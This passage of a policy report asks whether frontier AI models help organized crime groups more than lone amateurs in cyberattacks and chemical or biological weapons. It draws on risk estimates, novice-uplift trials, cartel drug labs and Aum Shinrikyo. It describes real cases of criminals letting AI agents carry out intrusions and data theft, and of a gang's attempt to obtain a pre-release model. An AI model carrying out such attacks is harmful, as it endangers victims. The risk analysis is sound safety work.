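| A hired specialist reaches 0.05 alone and 0.3 with the model | 2.1%, 12.6% | About 58 |

The group gains more per attempt than the amateur in every row, but the margin varies widely, and combining changes can erase it. If smuggling skills carried over poorly and the model raised the group's technical step only to 0.05, the group would gain half as much as the amateur. The argument is therefore a reason to look at crime groups separately, but the size of their advantage has to be determined from evidence, which differs a lot between hacking and biology.

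### Estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organization SaferAI, have made the most systematic attempt to quantify uplift in hacking. Their nine scenarios range from phishing by OC1 amateurs to espionage by OC5 state agencies. They first used past incidents to estimate the yearly harm without AI. Then they asked how each factor in that estimate would change as models solved harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

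Human experts worked on only one scenario, in which OC3 groups use ransomware against small businesses. Nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

In the ransomware scenario, the human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

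With the AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose most in the amateurs' phishing scenario. It fell in two others, espionage by OC5 agencies and ransomware attacks by OC3 groups on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would sometimes mislead or hinder skilled crews. But the researchers attribute part of the fall to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original data had, so the fall probably doesn't mean much.

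The researchers also found little evidence that AI lets OC3 ransomware groups move up to bigger victims. Their estimates show more attackers going after small firms but hardly any more going after large ones.

None of the nine attackers resembles a cartel. An OC3 group already has hackers, so these estimates can't show what a model adds for a group that has none. The lack of a steady pattern from weak attackers to strong ones suggests that uplift depends heavily on the target and the method, not that it is equal for everyone. A tenfold gain for every attacker is therefore only a convenient assumption.

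The estimates are also dated. In October 2025 the best model completed 55% of Cybench. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. Those estimates are considerably higher and, for Cybench at least, are now more relevant.

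### Criminals who let AI do the hacking

Actual intrusions are better evidence than estimates. Anthropic banned suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, one of whom went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and also collected login tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

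The people directing these attacks often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. They gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it. Anthropic concludes that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Across its cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed what the agents had stolen and turned it into money. A large crime group would be well placed to turn the stolen material into money, since it already launders money. Anthropic also notes that the techniques were familiar. AI reduced the labor and skill each attack needed and left the potential payoff about the same.

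The affiliates weren't beginners, though. One of them ran an automated search of 1.8 million Android apps for leaked credentials and built an online shop for stolen payment cards, but made careless mistakes that exposed the operation's servers. AI sped up an existing criminal trade, so the case is good evidence of what a cybercrime syndicate gains from a model but weaker evidence of what a trafficking organization would gain.

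The theft of Mexican government records comes closer to a case of attackers without much skill. In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) reports that a small group of independent hackers used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of records. The models helped them find weak points and valuable systems, get around defenses and build tools. The theft became public in February 2026, and the researchers who investigated it stressed that the hackers had no state backing. The hackers had some knowledge of cybersecurity but were unskilled compared with others who carry out such attacks. A cartel hunting for witnesses might use government records, but Neves doesn't connect these hackers with a cartel.

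Individuals can gain a lot too. In another of Anthropic's cases, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 European political parties and related organizations and got inside at least 14. Anthropic argues that criminal groups and state agencies now have the same advanced capabilities and differ mainly in intent. If the same is true of amateurs and crime groups, the assumption of equal uplift is roughly right for hacking.

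Others disagree about who benefits. Neves writes that criminals with modest resources gain the most from AI. But Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of widespread exploitation of software flaws by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" using AI, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Neves and Whitehouse may be describing different work. Reusing a known weakness takes less judgment than finding a new one, so a novice can probably leave more of it to a model.

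Finding new weaknesses is the part of hacking that most resembles research, and models now do some of it too. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who had Claude look for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One of their automated workflows turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. This small team was doing work that would once have taken a research department, although they were engaged in espionage rather than crime, and one had already interned at a security company.

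This worked partly because software can be tested automatically. The system tried each attack on a copy of the product and revised the attack until it succeeded, so an experienced person didn't have to judge each attempt. A crime group with no hackers could benefit from a similar loop if someone set it up.

Skilled criminals evidently think stronger models are worth having. A Russian-speaking gang that used to attack hotel booking systems went after about thirty companies in the AI industry in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to obtain a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all of them failed.

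### The rise in attacks in late 2026

The NCSC predicted in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, though unevenly. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), part of the agency's 2026 annual review, judged AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On November 3 the agency's chief, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws AI was uncovering.

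Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using automated hacking frameworks, many of them originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same AI tool. This suggests that they had equal access to the tool, but they may not have been equally successful with it.

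None of the weaknesses the NCSC saw attackers exploit were new. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they were noisy and so fairly easy to detect. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

A model's ability to keep trying at low cost matters most for victims that used to be too small to bother with. Meserole, who directs an industry body funded by the leading AI developers, expects automation to make poorly defended water, energy and healthcare operators and local governments worth attacking. A crime group could profit from that, especially if it already knows how to extort local businesses.

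For a cartel, though, much of this only lowers the price of something it could already buy, as the hired port hackers showed. Hacking is therefore closer to the table row in which the group can already hire most of the skill. In that row, the group still gains about twelve times as much as the amateur, but the multiple shrinks toward zero as the hired hackers get better.

### Novices in a real laboratory

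A model that could supply the missing knowledge would matter more in biology, where hiring is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of whether a model can do this.

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions and could try as often as they liked.

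Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

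When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. People with models also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with a model than without one.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But its results make a tenfold gain for complete novices using mid-2025 models look very unlikely.

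Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Neither using the models more nor uploading more pictures to them predicted success at growing cells.

In the bottleneck example, a model made the technical work ten times as likely to succeed. If the work were instead 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as the trial estimated, the crime group's overall chance of success would rise from 0.84% to about 1.2%. Its gain would still be 42 times the amateur's.

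### Novices at a computer

A second study got a far more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without models.

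The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with models were right between three and four times as often but still wrong most of the time.

Novices using models beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become better biologists than the experts. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored about 49% alone, and the novices using them scored about 25%.

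Models helped on every set of problems except a long virology exercise. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the literature search, where a model could have helped. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, part of a model's value is in finding the right document quickly, and a crime group could pay a graduate student to do that.

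### Tacit knowledge, and how both studies can be right

One of the two studies tested whether people could find correct answers, and the other tested whether they could make an experiment work themselves. The second task differs from the first mainly in requiring tacit knowledge.

Some of that knowledge is physical, such as how to keep a sample sterile while moving it between containers. Some is perceptual. An experienced researcher can see that a dish of cells is unhealthy, often without being able to list the signs. Some is specific to a particular laboratory and its equipment. One scientist quoted in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) found AI useful for drafting small pieces of an experiment but not for planning a whole one, which required knowing how the stations in his laboratory fitted together. Colleagues of another participant had considered automating the placement of fragile tissue samples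 under a microscope but decided that a person would do it more reliably.

A model can describe a technique, but a novice may not notice when they are doing it wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach such skills better than text does, which would explain why learners like YouTube.

Suppose a novice needs both a correct plan and the skill to carry it out. After weeks of searching online, he has a 50% chance of having a correct plan, and a model raises this to 90%. If his chance of carrying out the plan properly is 13% either way, his overall chance of success rises from 6.5% to 11.7%. A trial the size of Hong's would probably miss that improvement. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could greatly improve quiz results without a statistically detectable effect at the bench.

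The models of mid-2025 also made mistakes that mattered more in practical work than on paper. For one laboratory task, they frequently suggested the wrong genetic material and chemicals. Participants with models submitted their first orders sooner, but their orders were correct about as often as those of participants without models. A crime group's advantage is that it can order whatever materials it likes, but with help from these models it may still order the wrong ones.

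Some researchers think that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that argues this. Hong's trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, a task specialists had assumed was hard to pick up without a mentor. Models also do well on written tests of tacit knowledge. Zhang, who devised the six-attribute scheme for rating attackers, cites an OpenAI assessment in which the best models came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, with an open-weight model only slightly behind. But a written test can cover only the part of a skill that someone has put into words.

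Both novice studies used models from 2025, which are old for this field. Hong and colleagues say that newer systems designed for biology make fewer of the errors that held participants back, and they caution against treating their results as a worst case. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that a model can do more when software lets it plan and use other tools. These improvements should help more with choosing the right materials than with keeping a sample sterile.

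### What a crime group could add to the model

Hong's participants were in some ways closer to a rich crime group's recruits than to lone amateurs. The study gave them a fully equipped laboratory, supplies and hourly pay, which a cartel could afford and an amateur would struggle to get. About 95% of those who also had models still failed to finish. This is discouraging evidence for a group that hopes to succeed by giving a few loyal members a laboratory and access to a model.

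The trial's result would be less discouraging for a patient group. When the trial ended after eight weeks, participants with models were further along than those without. If some of the model users needed only more time, a group that can wait two years would benefit from a head start that counted as a failure in the trial. However, the participants did separate exercises, while a real group would also have to set up a laboratory and connect the steps into one project.

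A sensible group wouldn't use novices when it could hire one trained person, and models may help trained people more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts can use AI to bridge gaps between their own field and a neighboring one. Hong and colleagues similarly say that people who already know a subject can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. For a trafficking organization, the relevant employee might be a competent but unremarkable chemist with a large budget and a good model. Neither trial tested anyone like that. If such a chemist gained much more than a novice would, the crime group's advantage could exceed the original 42.

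A crime group that employed a novice with a model would still have to decide whether to believe him. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models who said they were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. Such certainty is a poor basis for spending several million dollars. A trained chemist would presumably be better at recognizing his own mistakes, though he might have good reasons to hide them from a cartel.

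## Could a crime group make weapons of mass harm, and would it want to?

Chemistry is the only science that large trafficking organizations practice routinely, so their drug laboratories are the best public evidence of how close they could come to making a weapon that kills or injures hundreds of people at once.

### Drug laboratories and chemistry students

The last stage of making fentanyl takes little education. A Mexican cook who dropped out of school at 12 told Reuters (2025) that he learned to make it as an apprentice in an illegal lab, and compared the work to making chicken soup. Making the ingredients takes harder chemistry, and the cartels import them. When the United States charged 28 Sinaloa Cartel figures in 2023, the deputy attorney general stressed that the cartel still relied on chemical companies in China, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Authorities Move Against Sinaloa Cartel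 and its Chemical Suppliers*.

The Sinaloa Cartel has tried to make these ingredients itself. The New York Times' *Mexican cartels lure chemistry students to make fentanyl* (2024) draws on interviews with three chemistry students, seven cooks, a recruiter and two senior operatives, all of whom worked for the cartel. One student described a hidden research lab where he worked with three classmates and three older men who had no training in chemistry. The bosses gave them a goal and left them to work out the method. The recruiter and all three students said the students hadn't succeeded yet, although the recruiter credited them with making the fentanyl stronger.

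President Claudia Sheinbaum rejected the *New York Times* story (Buttermann, 2024, *Mexico's Sheinbaum denies NYT claims of chemistry students lured into fentanyl production*). Her denial isn't very persuasive. A leaked Mexican intelligence assessment from 2020 had already found that the cartel appeared to be recruiting chemistry professors, and US officials told the *Times* that police had arrested many young chemists at fentanyl labs. But it is unclear how common this recruitment is.

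One student's terms were $800 up front and $800 a month, about twice the average pay of a chemist in Mexico. At that rate, a hundred students would cost about $1 million a year, which a large cartel could easily afford. But suitable people were evidently scarce. The recruiter had found only three in months of searching, because the others struck him as lazy, not bright enough or too talkative.

This is the clearest public example of a crime group paying for research instead of buying an existing skill. It shows that a cartel will fund uncertain work if success would help its main business. It also shows how badly such work can go when nobody in the laboratory is qualified to supervise it and, as one student said, bosses who dislike the results can make you "disappear". A frontier model might partly replace the missing supervisor. If the cartel used one for research, it would probably start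 with the drug ingredients it already wants.

### Why drug chemistry is poor preparation for biology

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of weapons programs at the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, thinks chemistry and biology require different kinds of skill. A trained person can follow a chemical recipe, he said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Drug makers also hear from customers when a batch is weak, a warning that someone making a biological weapon wouldn't get.

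Drug chemistry prepares a group better for chemical weapons than for biological ones, but it doesn't teach a large part of what an attack requires. A cartel makes a product that people take voluntarily, one dose at a time, so it has no experience of exposing a crowd to a chemical, or of doing so without poisoning its own members.

### Toxic drone payloads and smuggled plutonium

CSIS reports that Mexican authorities have seized drone munitions with "specialized chemical payloads", but it doesn't identify the chemicals or describe any injuries. In *Cártel de Jalisco Nueva Generación (CJNG) Improvised Chemical Weapons Use*, Bunker (2025) attributes a very small number of chemical attacks to the Jalisco cartel over about two and a half years. He thinks their main purpose was to frighten people, calls them "narco chemical terrorism", and wants US agencies to put the activity on a watch list.

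These reports suggest that at least one cartel has no strong taboo against toxic weapons, but they are poor evidence that it wants to kill large numbers of people with them. If a crude payload is enough to make villagers leave, the cartel has little reason to spend years developing a deadlier one.

In the most alarming case of criminals brokering radioactive material, Takeshi Ebisawa tried to sell nuclear material from Burma to a man he believed was an Iranian general in charge of a nuclear weapons program. US prosecutors have described Ebisawa as a leader in the yakuza, Japan's organized crime groups. In exchange for the material, he wanted weapons, including surface-to-air missiles, for an insurgent group. He suggested that plutonium would be even better than the uranium on offer. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in March 2026, according to DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced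 to 20 Years in Prison* (2026).

The "general" was working with an undercover agent from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A US laboratory found detectable quantities of uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium in samples that one of Ebisawa's partners had shown the agent. A detectable quantity can be tiny, so the finding doesn't mean the sellers had enough for a weapon. The public account also doesn't include a genuine buyer.

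Still, Ebisawa pleaded guilty, so there is little doubt that he was willing to make the deal. He treated plutonium much like the heroin and methamphetamine he was offering the same agent. He needed contacts rather than scientific training, so a frontier model would have helped him little.

### Aum Shinrikyo had the scientists

Aum Shinrikyo had much of what a cartel lacks. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and controlled about two dozen properties there. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. The cult was also rich. Zhang cites a figure of $69 million for its nerve agent program, which is more than the hypothetical cartel's whole budget.

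Aum Shinrikyo's biological program seems to have harmed nobody. In 1990 members spread a liquid that was supposed to contain a deadly toxin around several sites, including the Japanese parliament and Narita airport. The authorities didn't notice the attacks. Bleek reports that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) estimated in *Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult made about 450 tonnes of the liquid. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness afterward.

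The cult tried again in 1993 with a dangerous species of bacterium, but apparently had only a harmless strain. Neighbors complained about the smell, and police took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack two years later.

Bleek thinks both failures most likely happened because the cult never had a harmful organism. Even with one, it would probably have struggled to grow it and spread it effectively. The program's head knew about viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, so even a scientist in a neighboring field was missing important tacit knowledge.

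Aum's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). Members also murdered a man in Osaka with the nerve agent VX in December 1994, but most of the cult's other attempts to assassinate people with chemicals failed. These results fell far short of the cult's goal of hastening the apocalypse, despite years of work.

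Aum is imperfect evidence about what a cartel could do. Bleek blames Aum's biological failures as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task, and Aum's leaders were also interested in plasma guns and earthquake machines. A better-managed group might do better, and a good AI model might catch some of its mistakes, but the novice trials suggest that advice alone wouldn't give it the laboratory skill.

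*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recounts that after the subway attack, several American politicians and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. Nothing on the scale they feared happened in that time. This is a good reason to be cautious about similar forecasts, although the forecasters in the 1990s weren't considering AI models that could help with science.

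### The argument from motive

Aum's goals also differed from a cartel's. Zhang's six attributes cover only an attacker's means, so a cult and a cartel with the same people and money would get the same ratings even if only the cult wanted to kill thousands.

The usual argument that a crime group wouldn't attempt a mass attack is that it would threaten the group's profits. To keep making money, a group needs customers, suppliers, officials who take bribes, and police who give priority to other crimes. A mass attack would drive away many of these people and give governments a reason to commit almost any resources to hunting the group down. On this argument, the group's leaders would foresee these consequences and decide against an attack.

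Fentanyl is a problem for this argument, because traffickers already sell a product that kills their customers. About 42,000 people in the United States died from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, in the 12 months to April 2025, as Jacobson (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In December 2025, President Trump declared illicit fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction and warned that "organized adversaries" could use it in large terror attacks (The White House, *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, 2025).

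Jeffrey Singer, a physician at the libertarian Cato Institute, correctly objected in Michigan Public's *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war* (2025) that smugglers were meeting demand and not deliberately using fentanyl as a weapon. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* adds that conspiracies to commit terrorism with weapons of mass destruction are very rare, while fentanyl trafficking is everywhere. The overdose deaths come from a huge number of separate sales, so they are weak evidence that traffickers would carry out a single deliberate attack.

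But the deaths show that these groups will tolerate killing on an enormous scale if the business survives. So the argument from motive depends much more on fear of the response than on reluctance to kill. That fear may be weakening, because a group that already faces military attack for selling drugs has less to lose by doing something worse. By the end of 2025 the United States had gone beyond terrorist designations and was carrying out lethal strikes on alleged drug boats.

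The cost of a mass attack to a group can be written as:

expected loss = value of future business × (chance of survival without the attack − chance of survival with it)

Suppose the future business is worth $1 billion. The survival rates below are invented.

| Group's position | Survival without an attack | Survival with an attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 90% | 20% | $700 million |
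| Already under military pressure | 50% | 20% | $300 million |
| Close to destruction | 10% | 5% | $50 million |

A concession worth $100 million would tempt only the group close to destruction, while one worth $400 million would also tempt the group under military pressure. The calculation oversimplifies by treating a group as a single investor. A leader who expects to die in an American prison may care much more about avoiding extradition than about the future of the business, and his subordinates may disagree with him.

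### Medellín, Cosa Nostra and the fentanyl ban

The Medellín cartel's bombing campaign of 1989 was largely a fight against extradition. After the murder of the presidential candidate Luis Carlos Galán that August, Colombia's government revived extradition to the United States and cracked down on the cartel. Pablo Escobar's men responded with a wave of bombings. In November they blew up an Avianca airliner, killing all 107 people on board, apparently in an attempt to kill another presidential candidate, César Gaviria, who wasn't on the plane. The following month another bomb devastated the security service's headquarters in Bogotá.

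A simple version of the argument from motive would not have predicted Escobar's campaign, which even seemed to work for a while. Colombia's 1991 constitution banned the extradition of its citizens, and Escobar surrendered that year on favorable terms. But he escaped from prison in 1992, and the security forces killed him in December 1993. His cartel collapsed and the Cali cartel took over, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. Cali had relied more on bribery and less on open war, but police still arrested its main leaders in 1995.

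Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, also attacked the state after a legal defeat. In January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of hundreds of mafia members. That year the mafia murdered the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino with bombs. Italy sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily, imposed much harsher conditions on mafia prisoners and, in January 1993, arrested the organization's boss, Salvatore Riina. The mafia then bombed cultural and religious sites in Florence, Milan and Rome, killing ten people. Arrests continued, and the surviving leadership turned to a strategy that drew less attention.

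Italian courts later spent years examining whether officials had negotiated with the mafia to end the violence, and acquitted the officials in a final ruling in 2023. Whatever contacts took place, the campaign led Cosa Nostra to lose much of its leadership and much of the tolerance it had enjoyed.

Both groups misjudged what they could gain from violence, or accepted terrible risks because their leaders were already in danger. But neither needed a weapon of mass harm, because they wanted particular concessions from a government and conventional bombs were enough to show what would happen if it refused. Killing thousands of people might have made those concessions politically impossible.

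The announced fentanyl ban is closer to what the argument from motive predicts. In 2023, months after the US charged 28 Sinaloa cartel figures, banners signed in the name of Los Chapitos announced a ban on making and selling fentanyl in Sinaloa. The faction included three of the defendants, all sons of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán. If the ban was sincere, a crime group gave up a profitable but dangerous product because of pressure.

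Los Chapitos' ban on fentanyl may have been mostly publicity. The United States didn't drop the charges against them, and Mexico extradited one of the sons, Ovidio Guzmán, in September 2023. In late 2024, The New York Times interviewed people who were still making fentanyl for the Sinaloa Cartel and trying to improve it. They may have worked for another faction, so this doesn't prove Los Chapitos broke the ban. Either way, Los Chapitos apparently thought it worthwhile to look less responsible for the deaths.

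### How much comfort is there in the record?

There seems to be no public case of a profit-seeking crime group attempting a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack. Suppose 50 groups have been rich enough to try over the past 30 years, which gives 1,500 group-years without an attempt. By a common rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is 3 divided by the number of group-years, or 0.2% per group per year. Across 50 groups, that would still allow one attempt every ten years. In the earlier bottleneck example, this would carry as much risk as about four amateur attempts a year.

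The record may also be less complete than it looks, since even Aum's attacks of 1990 went unnoticed at the time. Part of the reason groups haven't tried is presumably that they didn't think they could succeed. If models made success more likely, the past rate would be a weaker guide to the future.

### Threats, sales and desperation

A group that wants to extort money doesn't need a working weapon if it can persuade the victim that it has one. A model could make such a bluff more convincing by supplying plausible technical language, which is much easier than helping to build the weapon. But extorting a government this way has many of the drawbacks of an attack. The threat would start a manhunt, and the government would have little reason to believe that paying once would end the demands. A discreet threat against a company seems more likely.

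A crime group can profit from selling weapons material without deciding to attack anyone itself. Ebisawa expected the Iranian general to use the plutonium, so he needed no reason of his own to want a nuclear weapon. The most plausible role for a trafficking organization in a mass attack may be to move a package for a client, perhaps without knowing what is inside. It could do that with its existing skills, and fear of retaliation would restrain it only if it knew or suspected what the package contained.

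A faction facing destruction has less to fear from retaliation, but it wouldn't have time for a two-year research project. It would need a weapon it already had or could buy quickly. After the death of the Jalisco cartel's leader, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, in 2026, residents of the Michoacán coast reported eight consecutive days of explosive attacks, and The Latin Times described a renewed presence of drones there. The cartel's motives are unclear, but if it was behind the attacks, it was using a familiar weapon in an area it already knew.

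### Crime groups that work for states

A state can give a crime group a motive it wouldn't otherwise have, as well as money, refuge and protection from prosecution. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime calls such arrangements "geocriminality". Its examples include Iranian hit squads that target exiles and a Russian campaign of sabotage and attempted assassinations in Europe.

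Researchers have counted the Russian cases most carefully. A study by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC documented 110 physical attacks and plots linked to Russia since 2022. It identified 131 people involved, at least 35 of whom had criminal backgrounds, according to The Odessa Journal. ICCT's update, *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), added 41 incidents, bringing the total to 151. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) gives the same total and notes that the culprits are hard to identify conclusively.

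Only about 27% of those 131 people had a known criminal background, and a criminal record doesn't make someone a member of an organized crime group. Russia seems to have relied heavily on cheap, disposable recruits. These cases are better evidence that states hire individual criminals than that they hire whole groups.

Iran's connection to Foxtrot, a Swedish gang, is a clearer example of a state using a group. Foxtrot may be responsible for around 35 murders and for several attacks and attempted attacks on Israeli targets in Europe since 2022, according to a BBC report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran-linked Foxtrot Network recruiting teenagers for murder attempts*. *Iran’s European proxies* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Foxtrot looks for recruits as young as 13. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, European security services warned of retaliation against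 Jewish and Israeli sites. According to ICCT's *Hybrid Threat Signals* (2026), these warnings seemed to be coming true.

These states mostly bought arson, sabotage and murder, which teenagers and petty criminals can carry out. A government would take a much larger risk by giving a gang a weapon of mass harm. It couldn't be sure that the gang would use the weapon as agreed, keep quiet or refuse a better offer. The Global Initiative points out that police and intelligence agencies can infiltrate these networks and turn their members into informers.

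A longer-term worry is that crime groups will learn from the states that hire them. The Cipher Brief argues that the groups wouldn't willingly give up the knowledge, access and infrastructure they gain from this work. A gang that has only supplied teenage gunmen probably hasn't learned much science, but hackers who have worked with an intelligence service could have learned a good deal, and they can use the same skills for extortion.

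### Cyberattacks need no wish for mass harm

The argument that crime groups have no motive to cause mass harm is much weaker for cyberattacks. Ransomware crews already make money by disabling systems that people need, including those of hospitals and fuel suppliers. A crew can therefore cause mass harm in its ordinary business, without intending to or noticing until it is too late.

In May 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the US East Coast, led the company to shut the pipeline down for several days. Drivers emptied filling stations across the Southeast. DarkSide, the group behind the ransomware, said it only wanted money and promised to check its partners' targets more carefully. US investigators recovered most of the bitcoin the company had paid, and DarkSide soon announced it was closing.

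Up to this point, the case fits the argument from motive, since the attackers went too far and lost a profitable operation. But the FBI later linked developers and money launderers from DarkSide to a newer group, ALPHV. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted ALPHV too, and its administrator responded by encouraging partners to attack hospitals, according to US agencies. Two months later, an ALPHV attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the US health system, left pharmacies and hospitals struggling to get paid. Its parent company paid a ransom of about $22 million.

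Police pressure seems to have made ALPHV less careful, which fits the example of the group close to destruction. ALPHV also had less to lose than a cartel, which can't easily move its territory, smuggling routes and corrupt officials to a new organization. Hackers can rename their group and keep most of their tools and contacts. If doing so preserved 90% of the value of their business, the secure group's expected loss would fall from $700 million to $70 million.

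Crime as a service makes restraint even harder, because the people who maintain the ransomware may care about its reputation, but a partner who rents it wants one large payment. DarkSide's promise to check targets suggests it hadn't been controlling its partners very closely.

Some malware also spreads beyond its intended victims. NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on Russian military intelligence, started in Ukraine in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage worldwide, according to the Global Initiative. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was destruction. A crime group could release such indiscriminate malware by mistake, but it would have less reason to do so deliberately, because it can't efficiently collect ransoms from victims it never meant to hit.

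Faster attacks leave less time to notice a mistake. The Global Initiative cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal hackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network. If an AI agent carries out most of the attack, the person in charge may not learn that the network belongs to a hospital until the agent has disabled it.

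## What would a separate tier change in practice?

A new tier of attackers is worth having only if it changes someone's decisions. A developer can check this in advance by listing what it would do with the tier and what it would do without it, then seeing whether the two lists differ.

A tier that could change a decision may still cost more than it is worth. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of persuading the developer to add a safeguard that would prevent $200 million in expected harm. On average, the trial is worth $20 million, twice its cost. If the chance were 3%, the trial would be worth $6 million, and the developer should spend the money on something else.

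A separate tier for crime groups could plausibly change four decisions: whom to recruit for trials, how much computing power to give the model in tests, how to check customers, and how to protect staff.

### A trial with hired help

Decisions about a model's safeguards and release can depend heavily on who takes part in a trial. In Amazon's latest trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with a little scientific training wrote plans for CBRN attacks, with or without a model, and experts graded the plans. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, and the results informed decisions about safeguards and release.

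Participants in the chemistry trial needed at least one college-level course but could not have a degree in the field, so the two graduates whom a cartel might hire would have been too qualified. Participants also planned alone for one or two days, playing someone with a history of radicalization. This design suited a study of low-skilled attackers, but the results are weak evidence of what a criminal business with money to spend could do.

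A trial for the rich, unskilled group could use teams of five people who have run warehouses, small companies or purchasing departments and have no training in science or hacking. Each team would get $1 million and six months to complete a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. The teams could hire two recent graduates each and pay contractors by the hour. Half the teams would also get access to the model.

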